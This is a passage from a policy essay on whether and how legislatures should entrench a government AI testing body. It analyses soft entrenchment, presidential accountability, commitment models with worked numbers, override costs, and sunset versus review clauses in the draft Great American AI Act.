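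Doran doubts that Congress can strictly bind its successors. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a later Congress could ignore an earlier one's voting requirement. In 2011 Congress capped much of its own spending for a decade, then relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Doran calls such measures "soft entrenchment" because they hinder a later majority without stopping it. The AI bills in Congress would also only hinder later majorities, so the democratic objection to them is weaker.

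Political support can also bind later governments. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe how President Franklin Roosevelt designed the Social Security pension program so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. The program's supporters protect it without any special voting rule. Levinson and Sachs argue that the democratic worries about legal entrenchment apply equally to entrenchment through political support. An AI testing body that survives because a few companies lobby for it isn't obviously more democratic than one protected by a statute, since voters can at least read the statute.

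The argument for presidential control that won in *Trump v. Slaughter* raises a different democratic concern. The Supreme Court wrote that officials must "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). This argument is strong for a regulator that can block a company's product, because if the regulator is wrong, voters need someone to blame who can fix the mistake.

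The accountability argument is weaker for a body that only tests models and publishes results. Such a body gives no orders, and its reports help voters judge what the president does about AI. A president whose officials can quietly stop the reports, as they did in June 2026, becomes less accountable. The argument therefore supports letting elected officials direct a testing body and requiring them to do so openly.

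### When the mandate may be wrong

Suppose a legislature can bind its successors to a mandate for testing AI. If the mandate is right, binding gains G, because experts and companies invest more in a body they expect to last. If it is wrong, binding loses L, because the mistake is hard to correct. With a probability q that the mandate is wrong, the legislature should bind when

(1 − q)G > qL

Equivalently, q must be below G/(G + L). If we invent values of 10 for G and 30 for L, the limit is 0.25, so the legislature should bind if it sees a one-in-five chance of being wrong, but not if it sees a one-in-three chance.

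The loss L depends on how long a mistake lasts. If a wrong mandate does 3 units of harm a year and takes ten years to change, L is 30. If it takes only three years, L is 9 and the limit rises to about 0.53. Outsiders may invest less when the mandate is easier to change, but even if that reduced G to 7, the limit would still be about 0.44. Making mistakes quicker to correct can therefore strengthen the case for a commitment.

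The pace of AI research raises q. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A statute that fixed such a threshold would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it. People also disagree about what the work is for. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts at least four meanings of "AI safety", including research on making systems pursue their intended goals and tests for dangerous abilities. Wallsten adds that early rules can do lasting damage because investment and talent organize around them, which makes a poor choice harder to reverse.

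Wallsten concludes that when technology changes faster than specific rules can, the only lasting investment is in the ability to evaluate and adapt. This favors making a testing body durable if its mandate is broad. Suppose a particular threshold has a 20 percent chance of becoming outdated each year, which gives it a 67 percent chance of being outdated after five years. A general instruction to examine the most capable models and report what they can do might have only a 2 percent chance each year, or about 10 percent over five years. With the limit at 25 percent, a legislature should commit to the general instruction but not to the threshold.

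Founders are likely to underestimate the chance that their mandate is mistaken, because they wrote it and believe in it. Agreement between parties that distrust each other is some evidence that this chance is low, though both parties can be wrong about the same technology.

### Waiting before binding

The formula compares binding now with never binding, but a government that doesn't bind today can still do so next year, when it may know more. *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) adds this choice to a model of monetary policy. In its numerical example, a permanent rule beats permanent discretion under all conditions. But if the government can adopt the rule later, it does better to wait under about 30 percent of conditions. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive.

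In the testing example, suppose q is 0.2. Binding now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the mandate is right but reduce the gain from 10 to 8. The legislature would bind next year only if the mandate proved right, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4. If the legislature can wait, it should bind immediately only if q is below about 0.06.

But a year rarely settles such a question, and the chance to bind future governments may not last. Wallsten cites work by Steven Callander (2025) that describes regulating a new industry as a race between policymakers learning how to regulate it and the industry gaining the political power to shape the rules. If the legislature had a one-in-five chance of still being able to pass the law next year, the limit would rise from 0.06 to about 0.22, nearly its original value.

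Haubrich and Ritter's result also applies to abandoning rules. If a government would lose something by abandoning a rule, uncertainty makes it reluctant to do so, because the rule might still prove useful. A testing body could therefore keep a doubtful mandate for years without anyone strongly defending it.

### A bad body that is hard to remove

A sound mandate doesn't guarantee good work. The companies that a testing body tests have the most reason to influence it, and could do so through fees, jobs or daily contact. If they succeed, the rules that protect the body from politicians also protect the companies' influence. Even without capture, a body might hire badly, keep running tests that no longer find anything, or reassure the public when it shouldn't. A long-lived bad body could be worse than none, since people would rely on its reports and see less need for another one.

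Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the mandate is wrong and an independent 15 percent chance that the body does bad work. The chance of at least one problem is then about 28 percent, which is above the 25 percent limit. A legislature could reasonably accept either risk alone but refuse both together.

Justice Neil Gorsuch expressed a similar doubt in his *Slaughter* concurrence. He wrote that it was not long before the hope of having specialists "neutrally and scientifically chart the Nation's path" seemed "quaint", according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. The foundation campaigns against agency power, but a supporter of AI testing could share Gorsuch's doubt, because expertise alone isn't enough to decide which dangers matter most.

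Posner and Vermeule have two answers to such fears. One is that interest groups may spend more to obtain an entrenched law but then less to defend it, so their total lobbying may not increase. The other is that legislatures already have powers that could do enormous harm, such as the power to tax, and nobody proposes taking those away. Both are good reasons not to forbid entrenchment altogether, but they don't help much in deciding whether to entrench a particular body. A legislature can reverse a bad tax the next year, whereas entrenchment is risky because it prevents legislatures from reversing mistakes.

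### Override at a known cost

The economist Susanne Lohmann (1992) found that partly binding a government can be better than binding it fully or not at all. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can still dismiss the banker if it accepts some loss. In ordinary times, dismissal isn't worth that loss, so the banker keeps inflation low. In an extreme shock, dismissal would be worth it, but the banker foresees this and gives the government enough of what it wants to avoid being dismissed. The government gets most of the benefit of committing to low inflation without being held to it in a disaster.

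Suppose a testing body promises to keep its findings about a company confidential for 90 days, and the promise secures cooperation worth 10 units a year. In an ordinary year, officials could gain 2 units by breaking the promise. In one year out of ten, criminals are already using a flaw that the testers found, and keeping quiet would do 50 units of harm.

- If officials can break the promise freely, companies expect them to, and cooperation is worth nothing.
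- If nobody can ever break it, cooperation is worth 10 a year, but emergencies cost an average of 5, which leaves 5.
- If breaking it costs 5, officials do so only in emergencies. The average cost is 0.5 a year, which leaves 9.5.

This assumes that companies will tolerate an exception in a real emergency. The result could be better still if the body's director foresaw the override and released the warning first, as Lohmann's central banker gives way to avoid dismissal. In either case, the cost of an override must be more than 2 and less than 50, much as the penalty for suspending a treaty promise must fall within a certain range.

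An override cost handles time inconsistency better than turnover risk. It stops governments that only weakly want the change, whatever their reasons. A new president who campaigned against the body might value closing it at 30, so an override cost of 5 would not be enough to stop them. A cost of 40 would be enough, and would still allow an override in the emergency. But if the president valued closing the body at 60, any cost high enough to prevent the closure would also prevent the emergency override.

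The consequences of overriding an oversight body must also be hard to avoid. A government that can underfund or redirect the body without anyone noticing can get much of what it wants from an override without facing those consequences.

### What to fix and what to leave open

Because some parts of a testing law are much more likely to become wrong than others, the law can protect them differently.

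| Part of the law | How easy to change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The body's existence and general purpose | Hard, by a new statute only | Governments will probably need to understand advanced AI for a long time |
| Protection for career staff | Hard, but covering only dismissal over their findings | Testers need to report bad news, and managers need to remove poor testers |
| The duty to publish | Hard, with fixed dates and room for secret details | Outsiders can see when the work stops |
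| The tests | Easy, by the technical staff | New models make old tests useless |
| Thresholds for which models to test | Fairly easy, after public notice | Developers need some warning, but any number will become outdated |

*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) gives another reason to keep thresholds flexible. Some legal changes cause about the same disruption whether they are large or small, for instance if every developer has to rewrite its procedures either way. Such a change has to be large to be worth making, but entrenchment encourages small ones. Suppose the right threshold has fallen from 100 to 40. The last legislator needed for a simple majority might agree to lower it to 45, while the last one needed for two-thirds is more attached to the old rule and won't go below 80. Lowering it to 80 may not be enough of an improvement to justify the disruption, in which case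 the threshold stays at 100.

Gilbert's earlier *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017) finds that when opinion keeps moving in one direction, an entrenched law eventually becomes as unstable as an ordinary one, and less popular. The same could happen to an entrenched threshold for AI models if the models keep improving.

If the tests are open to revision, a hostile director could replace hard tests with trivial ones. Posner and Vermeule discuss a similar trick in their bicycle example, where a later legislature leaves the ban in place but tells the park police to concentrate on litter. They think interpreters can recognize such evasion. For a testing body, it would help to require the director to publish reasons for dropping a test and to run the old and new tests side by side for a year, so that outsiders could see whether the new test was easier.

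### Expiry dates, reviews and explanations

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Posner and Vermeule call it the "mirror image" of entrenchment, because it also constrains a later legislature, which must act to keep the law. Thomas Jefferson thought in 1789 that every law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation ruled the next. James Madison replied that "the most violent struggles" would break out as the date approached, between people who wanted to revive the old laws and those who wanted to change them.

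The draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would limit its two main sets of duties for developers to three years, according to DLA Piper. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and let a licensed private auditor check twice a year whether they were following it. Developers of advanced models would also have to report serious safety incidents to the US center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the section-by-section summary on Rep. Jay Obernolte's website.

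The expiry date makes these duties easier to pass, because a legislator who thinks the duties may be mistaken risks only three years of harm. In the earlier example, where a wrong mandate did 3 units of harm a year, a three-year limit would reduce L from 30 to 9. The expiry date would also force Congress to look at the evidence. The draft's ban on state laws about AI development would expire after three years too, so companies would lose their protection from those laws at about the same time as the public lost the audits. Both sides would therefore have a reason to bargain over renewal.

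But the expiry date would also shorten the period over which auditors could recover their costs. Suppose a firm spends $6 million preparing for a license and earns $1.2 million from each audit after expenses. If licensing takes a year, it can carry out four audits of one developer before the law expires, earning $4.8 million. To break even on average, it would need at least a one-in-six chance that the law is renewed for another three years. That seems achievable, so the firm might go ahead. A firm that wanted to spend $15 million developing better methods would lose money even if it were certain of one renewal.

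A review clause keeps the law in force but requires someone to examine it by a fixed date. For example, an independent panel might report after three years on which duties had worked, and the relevant committees might then have to hold a hearing and respond in writing. Opponents couldn't end the law just by blocking a vote, so auditors and testers could plan further ahead. But Congress can ignore the report, whereas with an expiry date it has to act if it wants to keep the law.

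| Device | What happens if the legislature does nothing | Effect on outsiders' plans | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law ends | Shortens them unless renewal looks likely | A few opponents can block renewal |
| Review clause | The law continues | Changes them little | The legislature can ignore the review |
| Supermajority override | The law continues | Lengthens them if later legislatures obey the rule | A minority can protect a mistake |
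| Public explanation of an override | The override stands unless it has an expiry date | Lengthens them somewhat by exposing quiet changes | Officials can give an empty reason |

A review clause is probably better than a sunset clause for the US center's existence and general purpose, while short expiry dates suit particular thresholds and reporting duties. However, the draft act also puts a three-year limit on the section on the center itself. A supermajority rule looks least useful, since a later Congress could probably disregard it, and it would be hardest to justify to voters.

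Requiring an explanation, like the FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders, would leave the president in control of the officials. If this rule had applied in June 2026, a named official would have had to tell Congress why the center's reports were stopping and for how long. The official might have given only "national security" as the reason, but companies and foreign partners would at least have known about the pause from the start.

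Legislators could instead put the expiry date on the override, not on the body itself. Under British law, the Treasury can give the Bank of England instructions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but they lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. Similarly, an order to stop publishing AI test results could lapse after 90 days unless officials renewed it with a new public explanation. A government with a good reason could keep renewing the order, but having to defend it four times a year would make it harder to withhold results unnoticed.
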